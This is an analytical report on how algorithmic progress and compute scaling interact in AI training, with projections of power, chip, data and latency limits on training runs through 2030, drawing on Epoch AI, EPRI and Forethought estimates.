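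Training compute grew while algorithms improved, which makes their effects hard to separate statistically. Ho and colleagues assumed in 2024 that all developers had equally good algorithms at any given date. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could distort their estimate of algorithmic progress in either direction, and that true progress might be up to nine times slower than estimated.

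Much of the gain may not come from algorithms. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so progress of 10x a year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times more efficient. Epoch AI finds it hard to explain so large a gain by differences in the models' design. One possible explanation is better data, including training text generated by other models.

### When improvements depend on scale

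Multiplying compute by efficiency assumes that a new algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in every training run. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by training small language models with and without particular improvements.

Gundlach and colleagues found that most changes to the Transformer since 2017 saved less than half of the compute, and that the saving stayed about the same as models grew. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7x improvement over the older design, but the combined changes produced only 7.9x. Even after adding published estimates for improvements they did not test, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain at small scale, whereas the growth rate from Ho and colleagues (2024) implies about 22,000-fold.

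The Transformer was different because its advantage over the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, grew as the target got harder. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern Transformer to reach a fairly easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating this trend to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023 (about 10²² FLOP) accounts for most of the missing gain.

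| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of total, on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352x | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7x | 16% |
| Improvements that help equally at any scale | 2.6x | 12% |
| All changes | 3,360x | 100% |

The second row refers to a change in how developers use additional compute. In 2020, OpenAI researchers favoured larger models over more data. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that developers should increase both equally. The two approaches give similar results in small training runs, but the gap grows as runs get larger.

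These totals are extrapolated from much smaller training runs. The largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and according to Epoch AI, the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, about 100,000 times less than the 2023 figure. Better settings for the LSTM could also narrow the gap. The ICML conference's summary of the study gives a total of 6,930x, twice the current figure, which shows how sensitive the result is. The evidence that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale is stronger than the evidence for how large it becomes.

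The study may also understate how many improvements depend on scale. It assumes that mixture-of-experts models are twice as efficient at any size, but two other studies found gains of 7x and 20x, increasing with compute. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites both and comes from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI.

Forethought also calculates how much efficiency would have risen without larger training runs, apparently using an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' results. From 2017 to 2025, efficiency rose 21,400-fold as training compute grew. If training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it would have risen only 155-fold, mostly because of the switch to the Transformer. Efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7.

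In the 15x example, simple multiplication implies that algorithm-adjusted compute would still grow 3x a year if compute stopped growing. But if holding compute constant halves the number of efficiency doublings, as in Forethought's calculation, growth would fall to about 1.7x a year.

### The compute needed to find improvements

Developers also need compute to discover better algorithms, and their experiments already use more of it than final training runs do. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes improvements that help most at high compute from those that help at any scale. Writing about this research in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Josephson concludes that the improvements with the largest benefits at scale also take the most compute to find and test.

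The experimental evidence for this is limited. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Josephson's article objected that the team had tested only one improvement of the first kind, a form of attention that uses less compute, and that the results were unclear. But Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has described the same problem, saying that many ideas work well in small tests and then fail in large ones. A developer with few chips can't easily tell which ideas will work at large scale.

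More chips can raise algorithm-adjusted compute by making the final training run larger and by letting researchers run the experiments that make it more efficient. The usual calculation counts the second effect entirely as algorithmic progress.

### Does frequent measurement solve the problem?

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Forethought, November 2026), Davidson asks whether AI systems that do AI research could improve algorithms faster and faster without more hardware. If past algorithmic gains depended on growing compute, they would overstate what such systems could achieve. Davidson argues that this scale dependence matters much less when companies measure progress often.

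Davidson illustrates the size of the error with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Matching the 2026 model with the 2025 algorithms would take 10²⁶ FLOP, so efficiency appears to have improved 3.3x. To remove the effect of scale, the company also trains a model with the 2026 algorithms and only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 algorithms need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that smaller model, the gain at constant compute is 2.5x.

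The error is small because compute has only tripled between the two measurements. Also, the 2025 algorithms already include the Transformer, so its growing advantage over the LSTM doesn't count as new progress. Gundlach and colleagues similarly point out that measured progress depends on the baseline. A series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts models appears to become 63% more efficient each year compared with an LSTM, but doesn't improve at all compared with an ordinary Transformer, over which they assume a constant twofold gain.

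Davidson's reasoning is sound for measurements of this kind, but he is guessing that companies make them, and he asks the companies to publish the results. His reasoning doesn't correct public estimates that compare models many years apart. Small errors in the annual growth rate also compound. After five years, growth of 3.3x a year gives about 410-fold progress, while 2.5x gives about 98-fold.

The adjustment also covers only improvements that researchers have already found, some of which they might have missed if compute had stayed constant. According to Forethought's *Notes*, larger training runs make scale-dependent improvements easier to recognise, since even a badly built Transformer would now clearly beat an LSTM. The same effect could speed up future progress, because each new scale may reveal improvements that nobody could have found before.

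### How much progress comes from scale?

In 2024, Epoch AI wrote that increases in scale had produced about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over the previous decade. This closely matches a calculation by Ho and colleagues (2024). They estimated that between 2014 and 2023, better algorithms had been worth a 22,000-fold increase in compute, while actual training compute had grown about a million-fold. Together, these make a 22-billion-fold increase:

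> share from compute = ln(1 million) ÷ ln(22 billion) = 58%

Ho and colleagues describe the result as "slightly under two-thirds". They also warn that no model in their data showed an efficiency gain close to 22,000-fold.

A second approach uses Shapley values, which average the effect of each factor over every order in which the factors could be added. Larger models and datasets accounted for 60–95% of the improvement, depending on the two models compared. Between a 2012 language model and GPT-3, the share was 81%.

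Algorithms account for more of the progress in newer estimates. In Ho and colleagues' 2025 analysis, the capability of the best models rose by 0.55 units a year, and about 0.30 of that would have happened without additional compute. Additional compute therefore accounted for a little under half of the progress. But the estimate of progress without it ranges from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, so the share from compute could be anywhere from about 10% to 80%. Epoch AI points out that models have recently improved without much growth in training compute, which better data could explain.

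Scale-dependent improvements are harder to credit to either algorithms or compute, because they require both an invention and enough compute to benefit from it. With Gundlach and colleagues' total algorithmic gain of 3,360x and the same million-fold growth in compute, compute growth accounts for 63% of the combined increase. Crediting compute growth with the Transformer and the better balance between model size and data as well raises its share to 96%.

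## How large could training runs be by 2030?

A developer could probably train a model with about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, according to a 2024 analysis by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI. That is 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4 used, and about 400 times as much as Grok 4. Sevilla's team expected electricity to be the tightest limit, followed by the supply of chips. Forecasts of US power supply have risen since then, but the largest known training run has fallen behind the trend they extrapolated.

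### The projection and its four limits

The figure of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP comes from extending past growth. Sevilla and colleagues started with Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 and assumed six more years of growth at 4.1x:

> 3.8 × 10²⁵ × 4.1⁶ ≈ 1.8 × 10²⁹ FLOP

They then estimated the largest run that each of four physical limits would allow, assuming runs last two to nine months. The ranges are 80% intervals.

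| Limit | What one run could use in 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power, single campus | 1 to 5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power, several sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 450 trillion to 23 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency (unavoidable delays) | | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

A run has to fit within all the limits at once, so the lowest one determines its size.

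### Power

The calculation starts with Llama 3.1 405B, whose cluster of 16,000 H100s needed 27 megawatts. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Other equipment in the servers roughly doubles that, and cooling and power distribution add another fifth, for a total of about 1,700 watts per chip.

The run projected for 2030 is about 5,000 times larger, but Epoch AI expected three changes to reduce the power it needs:

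- Chips do 1.28x as much work per watt each year, or about 4x over six years.
- Training in FP8 instead of a 16-bit format doubles the work per watt.
- Runs last 20% longer each year, or about 3x over six years, which spreads the same energy over more time.

Together, these changes reduce the power required by a factor of 24:

> 5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 208
>
> 208 × 27 MW ≈ 5.6 GW

Epoch AI rounds this to 6 GW. For comparison, all US data centres together used about 20 GW on average in 2024, and large aluminium smelters, which are among the factories that use the most power, used up to about 1 GW.

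The next table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Assumption | Values compared | Power needed in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in training compute | 3.6x or 4.9x a year | 2.4 or 16 GW |
| Length of the run | 216 or 100 days | 5.6 or 12 GW |
| Number format | FP8 or 16-bit | 5.6 or 11 GW |
| Improvement in work per watt | 40% or 26% a year | 3.0 or 5.6 GW |

The growth rate of compute has the largest effect because it compounds over six years. The two growth rates are the ends of the interval for frontier models since 2018, and going from the lower to the higher also increases the size of the run from 8 × 10²⁸ to 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

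The power needed for a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP depends most on the run's length, which is also the most doubtful assumption. The calculation uses a length of 216 days, three times Llama's 72, but many recent frontier runs have lasted close to 100 days. At 100 days, the run would need 12 GW.

A single campus is unlikely to supply that much. Northern Virginia, the largest data-centre hub in the United States, had about 5 GW of capacity across nearly 300 data centres in 2024 and might reach 10 GW by 2030. Epoch AI thought campuses of up to 5 GW would probably be possible. A campus of that size would take more than 300 days to reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP and would reach only about 7 × 10²⁸ in 100 days.

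A developer could get more power by training across several sites. To estimate how much, Epoch AI assumed that the capacity of US data centres would grow 15% a year, from 40 GW to about 90 GW in 2030. Uses other than AI would take 60 GW of this. The company with the largest share might control 33% of the remaining 30 GW and devote 80% of its share to one run:

> (90 − 60) GW × 33% × 80% ≈ 8 GW

This result is sensitive to the growth rate of total capacity because it depends on the difference between two large numbers. If total capacity grew 10% a year instead of 15%, only about 11 GW would be left for AI, and the largest run could use 3 GW. At 20% a year, the largest run could use about 15 GW.

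Epoch AI assumed that the power supply would not exceed the forecasts of utilities and independent analysts. Developers could pay for new power plants, since it estimated that power would cost only about 40% as much as the GPUs by 2030. Gas and solar plants take less than two years to build, but new transmission lines in the United States typically take about ten years.

### Chips

At 40% utilisation in FP8, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need the equivalent of about 16 million H100s for six months, or 29 million for 100 days.

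In 2024, two late-stage manufacturing steps limited the supply of AI chips: advanced packaging, which joins processor dies to stacks of memory, and production of the memory itself. Silicon wafers were less of a problem. The two million H100s expected that year would have used only about 5% of the capacity for that generation of chips at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes NVIDIA's chips.

Epoch AI projected that GPU production would grow 30% to 100% a year, in line with growth in chip packaging and memory. It assumed that a single training run could use 16% to 40% of the world's chips. In the median case, a developer would have 100 million H100-equivalents, enough for a run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

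Sales since then are consistent with a supply this large. Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If the total grows 2.5x a year, it will reach about 790 million by the end of 2029. OpenAI had about 9% of the total at the end of 2025. With the same share four years later, it would have about 70 million, enough for a 100-day run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The run would occupy roughly 40% of those chips, a far larger share than developers have recently devoted to one run.

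### Data

A larger model also needs more training data. Epoch AI used the rule that training is most efficient with about 20 tokens per parameter. Combined with the usual six operations per parameter per token, this gives:

> training compute = 6 × (tokens ÷ 20) × tokens = 0.3 × tokens²

A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would therefore use about 820 trillion tokens to train a model with 41 trillion parameters. That is more than 50 times as much data as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

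Text alone might not provide enough training data. Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web contained about 500 trillion tokens after removing duplicates, which would support a training run of about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The internet also had roughly 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. If each image or second of video is worth 22 tokens of text, images and video add the equivalent of 440 trillion tokens. The total of 940 trillion would support 2.7 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

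The range for data is so wide partly because the value of 22 tokens is a guess, and plausible values run from 2 to 290. Errors in this value are squared in the compute estimate, because ten times as much data allows 100 times as much compute. Even if there are enough tokens, it is unclear how much a model's reasoning would improve from training on video.

Developers may also need more data than the rule implies. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 39 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would take 1,100 trillion tokens. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, could exhaust the data at a tenth of the compute or less.

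Models could generate some of the missing data themselves. Epoch AI considered a model with *N* parameters that writes training text for a successor trained with ten times as much compute. To produce text good enough for the successor, the older model would reason through each answer at ten times the usual cost:

> generating a token: 10 × 2*N* = 20*N* FLOP
>
> training on it: 6 × √10 × *N* ≈ 19*N* FLOP

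The successor would have √10 times as many parameters because developers would use the extra compute to increase the model's size and its data by the same factor. Generating the text would take about as much compute as training on it, so the total compute would double. This method was speculative in 2024, when nobody had shown that it worked for pre-training frontier models. Training on too much generated text can also make a model worse.

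A year later, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argued that human-written text might run out before 2030 but that data as a whole would not. It gave the example of DeepSeek-R1, which needed only tens of millions of tokens of human-provided problems to generate trillions of tokens for reinforcement learning. A shortage of human-written text is therefore more likely to change what developers use compute for than to stop its growth.

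### Latency

Adding chips speeds up training only to a point, because some steps have to happen one after another:

1. A model adjusts its parameters after each batch of tokens, and the next batch can't start until it has done so.
2. Within a batch, the layers also run in order, first forwards and then backwards. Each layer has four matrix multiplications in a row, which makes eight per batch.
3. Each multiplication has a minimum duration. On NVIDIA's A100, the calculation takes at least 4.5 microseconds, and eight connected GPUs need another 9.2 to combine their results. Eight multiplications therefore take at least 110 microseconds per layer.

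Together, these delays set a minimum time for the whole run:

> minimum time = delay per layer × number of layers × (training tokens ÷ tokens per batch)

In a very large cluster, the chips that share a multiplication are in different servers, so messages between them take longer. Epoch AI estimated a delay of about 400 microseconds per layer for a cluster of 300 million H100s.

Even then, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be well within the limit. If developers keep adding layers as they have in the past, a model with 41 trillion parameters would have about 420. With 60 million tokens per batch, a figure rumoured for GPT-4, the run would take 13.6 million batches:

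> 400 microseconds × 420 × 13.6 million ≈ 2.3 million seconds, or 26 days

The minimum training time grows with the model. If parameters and tokens both increase tenfold, training compute rises 100-fold and the minimum time rises about 19-fold, because training takes ten times as many batches and the model has nearly twice as many layers. At 400 microseconds per layer, the minimum time would reach nine months at about 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

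Larger batches would reduce the number of steps, but only up to a point. Epoch AI estimates the limit at 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP, assuming that the useful batch size grows roughly with the cube root of the model's size. Developers could also raise the limit by putting more GPUs in each server, connecting servers more directly or using fewer layers.

Training across distant sites adds another delay. Epoch AI considered an 11,000-kilometre fibre-optic ring linking the main US data-centre hubs, where exchanging updates would take at least 110 milliseconds per batch. Over 13.6 million batches, that would add about 17 days. The sites would also need connections with far more capacity than a single 2024 network switch. Epoch AI expected connections between sites to carry 4 to 20 quadrillion bits per second by 2030, enough for a training run of at least 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

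### What later forecasts changed

*AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, projects training runs of about 10²⁹ FLOP and 10 GW by 2030, with the largest models using 1,000 times as much compute as those of 2025. These figures don't quite match, because 10²⁹ FLOP is only 200 times the compute of Grok 4, a 2025 model, and 1,000 times Grok 4's compute would be 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) worked with Epoch AI on a more detailed power forecast. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) uses this formula:

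> growth in power = growth in compute ÷ (growth in run length × growth in efficiency)

If training compute grows 4.2x a year, run length grows 10–20% a year and efficiency improves 33–52% a year, the power needed for the largest run would grow 2.2x to 2.9x a year. It would rise from about 100 MW in early 2025 to 1–2 GW in 2028 and 4–16 GW in 2030. Most of the 2030 range is above the 6 GW projected in 2024.

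The forecast may be too high if training runs stop getting longer. Developers could then build larger clusters, as the formula implies, or accept slower growth in compute. Epoch AI also warned that this much power might not be available by 2030, since the forecast covers demand and doesn't model supply in detail.

Forecasts of power supply have risen. EPRI and Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that US AI data centres could have more than 50 GW of capacity by 2030, compared with the 30 GW assumed a year earlier. If one training run could use 26% of that, as in the earlier calculation, it would have 13 GW. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) projects that data centres of all kinds will consume 9–17% of US electricity in 2030, 60% higher than in EPRI's previous scenarios.

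Power still looks like a tighter limit than chip supply. EPRI and Epoch AI expected more than 100 GW of AI capacity worldwide by 2030. If the average chip does four times as much work per watt as an H100, 100 GW can power about 240 million H100-equivalents. That is less than a third of the 790 million there would be if chip sales kept growing at their recent rate.

A single run also can't use more than all the world's AI chips. According to *AI in 2030*, frontier runs used about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing power in 2025, and that total was growing 2.3x a year. If run length and utilisation stay the same, increasing training compute 4x a year would raise the share to 40% after five years, and increasing it 5x a year would raise the share above 100%. Training compute can therefore keep growing 5x a year until 2030 only if installed computing power grows faster than 2.3x a year,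 runs become longer, or utilisation rises.

### What the largest planned sites could train

Colossus 2, the largest site on Epoch AI's list in November 2026, has a projected capacity of about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. One million H100-equivalents, each with a 16-bit peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, could do the following in 100 days at 40% utilisation:

> 10⁶ × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 8.64 million seconds × 0.4 ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP

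The table shows the same calculation for the largest sites that Epoch AI expected by the start of 2028. The dates and sizes are projections, and construction could fall behind schedule.

| Site | Expected date | H100-equivalents | 100-day run in BF16 (FLOP) | 100-day run in FP8 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | July 2026 | 1.1 million | 3.8 × 10²⁷ | 7.6 × 10²⁷ |
| Goodnight (Google DeepMind) | October 2027 | 2.0 million | 6.9 × 10²⁷ | 1.4 × 10²⁸ |
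| QTS Cedar Rapids (no user listed) | November 2027 | 3.5 million | 1.2 × 10²⁸ | 2.4 × 10²⁸ |
| Hyperion (Meta) | January 2028 | 3.7 million | 1.3 × 10²⁸ | 2.6 × 10²⁸ |

If Meta used all of Hyperion for one training run starting in January 2028, the run would end in April. By then, growth of 4x a year from Grok 4 would put the record for training compute at 2.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and growth of 5x a year would put it at 4.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Hyperion could therefore keep up with the 4x trend in FP8, but not the 5x trend.

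A 100-day run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about eight sites of Hyperion's size. The planned record for a single site grows about 2.7x a year from May 2026 to January 2028. At that rate, one site could be large enough in early 2030, but it would need about 12 GW, more than twice the power of the largest campus that Epoch AI considered likely. The run would therefore probably have to use several sites.

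### Feasible and expected are different claims

Sevilla and colleagues estimated what the supply of power, chips and data would allow if a developer wanted to train such a model and could pay for it. They estimated that the hardware for a three-month run would cost about $200 billion, but did not try to predict whether anyone would spend that much. *AI in 2030* predicts that growth of 4x to 5x a year will probably continue. EPRI and Epoch AI also give continued growth at this rate as their best guess, but they say it must eventually end, "almost certainly by the 2030s", and could slow sooner.

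These forecasts are not independent, since Epoch AI worked on all of them and the later ones rely partly on the 2024 analysis.

A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP may not be feasible by 2030. That figure is the midpoint, on a logarithmic scale, of the 2024 range for the largest run that power across several sites could support. If the probabilities are symmetrical around the midpoint, the chance that there would be enough power for the run was only about even, and a shortage of chips or data could lower it further. Supply forecasts have risen since then, which improves the odds.

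The growth rate mainly determines when the largest training run would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The table starts from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025. The 2.4x rate is the growth from more and faster chips alone, with no increase in training time.

| Growth per year | Reaches 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP | Largest run in July 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 5x | Early 2029 | 1.6 × 10³⁰ |
| 4x | Late 2029 | 5 × 10²⁹ |
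| 2.4x | Mid-2032 | 4 × 10²⁸ |

At 5x a year, the largest run in July 2030 would be close to the top of the 2024 range for power and above the median for chips. The 2024 analysis therefore gives little reason to think growth could continue at 5x a year until then.

The first two dates are also probably too early, because the largest training run has not grown that fast since July 2025. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, took an estimated 0.5 to 1.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If growth resumes from there, the largest run will reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP between early 2030 and early 2031 at 4x a year, or between mid-2029 and mid-2030 at 5x a year.

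## What could slow or speed up the growth before 2030?

If training compute keeps growing 4x to 5x a year, the largest runs will use a growing share of the world's AI chips, because the total stock grows more slowly. The leading developers used less than half of that stock at the end of 2025, so they have room to grow for a few more years. A lack of larger data centres could hold back single-site runs in 2027, and limits on spending could slow growth towards the end of the decade.

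### An earlier prediction

Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser (2022), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argued that growth could not continue at the pace of the 2010s. Their paper, *AI and Compute*, projects forward the 3.4-month doubling time from OpenAI's 2018 post of the same title. They used Google's cloud prices, about $450 for 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and first assumed that prices would stay constant and that developers could get as many chips as they could pay for.

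| The largest run would cost as much as | Date |
|---|---|
| The US National Ignition Facility ($3.5 billion) | October 2022 |
| The search for the Higgs boson ($13 billion) | May 2023 |
| A year of the Apollo programme, as a share of GDP ($450 billion) | October 2024 |
| The entire US economy | June 2026 |

Even if the compute that a dollar buys doubled every two years, the last date would move only to May 2027. Chips would run out even sooner, because by December 2025 a single run would need every AI chip in every data centre for three years. Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two to three years, if it had not already.

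They were right about that trend, which would have required about 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP by July 2025, 1,000 times what Grok 4 used. But compute kept growing 4x to 5x a year, and they were too pessimistic about shorter number formats, which they thought were close to their practical limits. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* later reported that compute for the largest models was growing more slowly in the early 2020s and that demand for them seemed to be slowing too, but spending on AI data centres has since surged.

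The same cost test is much less restrictive at today's growth rates. Suppose a run costs $1 billion in 2026, the top of Infobae's range for GPT-6 Astra. If training compute grows 4x a year and compute per dollar grows 1.35x, the cost triples each year. It would reach about $80 billion in 2030 and would not match the current size of the US economy until around 2036.

### The share of the world's chips

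One run's share of the compute stock depends on its training compute and on how much work the world's chips could do in the same time. At 40% utilisation in BF16, an H100 performs about 3.4 × 10²¹ FLOP in 100 days:

> share = training compute ÷ (3.4 × 10²¹ × H100-equivalents in operation)

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025, assuming chips take three months to install. The stock tripled that year, so there were about 9.2 million in July, when Grok 4 came out. A 100-day training run of Grok 4's size (5 × 10²⁶ FLOP) would have used 1.6% of that stock.

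The table extends this share using growth factors for training compute and for the stock.

| Growth in training compute | Growth in stock | July 2025 | July 2028 | July 2030 | Share passes 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | 3.3x | 1.6% | 2.8% | 4.1% | Early 2035 |
| 5x | 3.3x | 1.6% | 5.5% | 13% | Late 2029 |
| 4x | 2.5x | 1.6% | 6.5% | 17% | Mid-2029 |
| 5x | 2.5x | 1.6% | 13% | 51% | Early 2028 |

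Using 10% of the world's AI compute for one training run would already be difficult. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's operating AI compute for all purposes at the end of 2025. A developer with a fifth of the world's chips, for example, would have to set aside half of them for more than three months. A share of 51% is implausible because it exceeds what the five leading developers combined used at the end of 2025.

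The rows with 2.5x growth are closer to current conditions, because growth in the stock is slowing towards that rate. Training in FP8, which doubles the H100's peak speed, would halve every share in the table. That would delay the 10% mark by one year in the last row and by about 18 months in the row above it.

The largest known training runs have recently used a smaller share of the world's stock of AI chips. Grok 3's 100,000 H100s were about 2% of the stock at the end of 2024. GPT-6 Astra's reported 100,000 Blackwell GPUs are equivalent to about 220,000 H100s, less than 1% of the stock in mid-2026. A worldwide shortage of chips therefore doesn't explain why the record for training compute has grown so slowly since Grok 3.

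### Paying for the chips

Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Oracle pay for much of the construction. Epoch AI compared their capital spending with their operating cash flow, the cash their businesses generate before any investment. From mid-2023 to early 2026, spending grew about 70% a year and cash flow about 23%. If these trends continue, their combined spending will exceed their combined cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Oracle's spending already exceeded its cash flow, and Amazon's was about to. Alphabet would follow in early 2027, Meta in the third quarter of 2027 and Microsoft a year after that.

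These dates are simple extrapolations, and starting the cash-flow trend at a different point moves the combined date one quarter earlier or later. All five companies are still profitable, because accounting rules spread the cost of equipment over its useful life. But capital spending is straining their cash. The Next Web (2026) reports that Amazon had $1.2 billion left after capital spending in the year to March 2026, down from about $26 billion a year earlier, even though its operating cash flow rose 30%.

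The companies can keep increasing their spending by using savings, borrowing or selling shares. Alphabet has raised $85 billion by selling shares, and Amazon has sold bonds, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. FactSet (2026) describes large leasing deals. If the companies could no longer raise outside money and their spending could grow only 23% a year, the capacity installed each year would grow about 1.6x instead of 2.2x, assuming each dollar buys 1.3x as much compute as the year before.

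So far, lenders have been willing to fund even young companies. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes nearly $50 billion of debt behind a programme that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. About $34.5 billion pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs. A separate company borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, using the lease payments to repay the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which helps make the chips, covers losses on $30 billion of the debt. The other $15.2 billion pays for five data centres, and Google has promised to cover part of the losses if the company renting them defaults.

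Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. The case supports that conclusion for the next year or two, but Broadcom's guarantee covers 87% of the chip debt. Lenders charged 8.5% interest on the unguaranteed part and 5.75% on most of the rest. Broadcom and its partners want to finance more than 20 gigawatts this way by 2028. At the same price, the chips alone would cost almost $700 billion, and the guarantors would carry much larger risks.

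### Waiting for larger sites

Companies that raise money today can't quickly build a much larger data centre. According to Epoch AI, the biggest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. That is fast for construction but slow compared with the growth of training compute, which doubles every six months. Most sites due to open in 2027 are therefore already under construction.

Epoch AI expects no site to pass Colossus 2 until Google's Goodnight site reaches 2.0 million H100-equivalents in October 2027. If the largest site's capacity instead grew 3.3x a year from Colossus 2's projected 1.1 million in July 2026, it would reach 4.9 million by October 2027. Colossus 2 could complete a 100-day training run of about 7.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in FP8. If training compute grew 5x a year from Grok 4, it would pass that level in spring 2027; at 4x a year, it would do so in mid-2027. A run on a single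 site would then fall behind the trend for the rest of the year.

The lull affects the size of the largest single site more than the total compute available. By mid-November 2026, Meta's Prometheus, OpenAI's Abilene site in Texas and the QTS site in Cedar Rapids were each due to have about 1 million H100-equivalents. Abilene and the two Fairwater sites that OpenAI shares with Microsoft would have 2.2 million between them. A developer that could train efficiently across such sites would not have to wait for Goodnight. Epoch AI may also have missed a larger site, since its data covers only an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute.

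### Competition from customers

A chip that is serving customers can't be used for training. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that the number of tokens processed had grown about 10x a year, both at Google and across all providers, while the world's capacity to produce tokens with a model of fixed size had grown 3.4x a year.

The two growth rates are hard to compare. Many tokens come from small, cheap models, and more efficient models can meet the same demand with fewer chips. Epoch AI estimated that NVIDIA's newest chips could produce between 500 million and 20 billion output tokens per second at the end of 2025, depending on the length of the requests. It estimated demand at 200 million to 4 billion, based partly on heavy use by software engineers. These ranges overlap too much to show whether capacity was already short.

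Developers' behaviour is better evidence of a shortage. Axios reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's paying customers faced usage limits and outages because its servers could not keep up with demand. According to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, OpenAI began shutting down its video generator, Sora, as use of its coding assistant surged. The hourly price of renting a GPU also rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI.

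Serving more customers can considerably slow the growth of training compute. If OpenAI's capacity quadrupled in a year but the share used to serve customers rose from about half, as in 2025, to three-quarters, research and development compute would only double. OpenAI could still keep the compute for its largest training run growing faster by cutting experiments, but it would have less compute for finding better algorithms.

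Serving customers leaves fewer chips for training in the short term, but the revenue lets AI companies afford larger clusters a year or two later.

### What happens when budgets stop rising?

*Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post from 2025, argues that growth will slow sharply unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success. From the cluster that trained GPT-4 in 2022 to the one planned for Abilene in 2026, the post estimates that computing power grows about 3.55x a year, mostly because of higher spending. On the same trend, a training system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. The post considers the first figure just about plausible and the second probably implausible.

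If budgets then stopped growing, new systems would improve only as fast as computing per dollar, about 1.4x a year. At that rate, repeating the 2,000-fold increase projected from 2022 to 2028 would take another 22 years. Longer training runs could make up the difference only temporarily, because run length also has a practical limit.

Commenters thought the slowdown would be milder. One expected growth of about 1.56x a year from more chip production and better hardware. Another said that data centres would become cheaper if NVIDIA's profit margins shrank, which could happen. The author replied that even removing most of the margin would give only a one-time gain, worth less than three years of growth at 1.4x a year.

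Growth in the compute stock would also slow more gradually than growth in new systems, because old chips keep working. If spending stayed at its 2026 level and compute per dollar rose 1.3x a year, the stock would still grow about 1.8x in 2027 and 1.5x in 2029. The slowdown could start before budgets stop rising. The $140 billion system would have the computing power of about 15 million H100s, four times as much as Hyperion, the largest site Epoch AI expects by the start of 2028.

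### Pauses for safety

Developers can also choose to slow down, as OpenAI did temporarily in the summer of 2026 to strengthen its safeguards. The company has called for shared AI safety limits.

Epoch AI's figures for Anthropic's spending and Broadcom's TPU shipments show that investment in compute kept rising in the third quarter. The figures don't cover how OpenAI used its own chips, but they give no sign that its slowdown reduced the industry's demand for chips. A company that pauses training usually still has to pay for its chips, and it can use them to serve customers.

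The lasting effect of a pause depends on what limits the next training run. If the limit is the number of chips, a developer can start the next run on a larger cluster after the pause and return to the old trend. If developers need the lost time to prepare larger runs, they stay behind the old trend by the length of the pause. With growth of 4x a year, a six-month delay then leaves training compute at half the old trend at every later date.

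An agreement to grow more slowly would have a smaller effect at first but a larger one over time. Growing 3x instead of 4x a year for four years would leave training compute 3.2 times lower, about the same as a ten-month delay.

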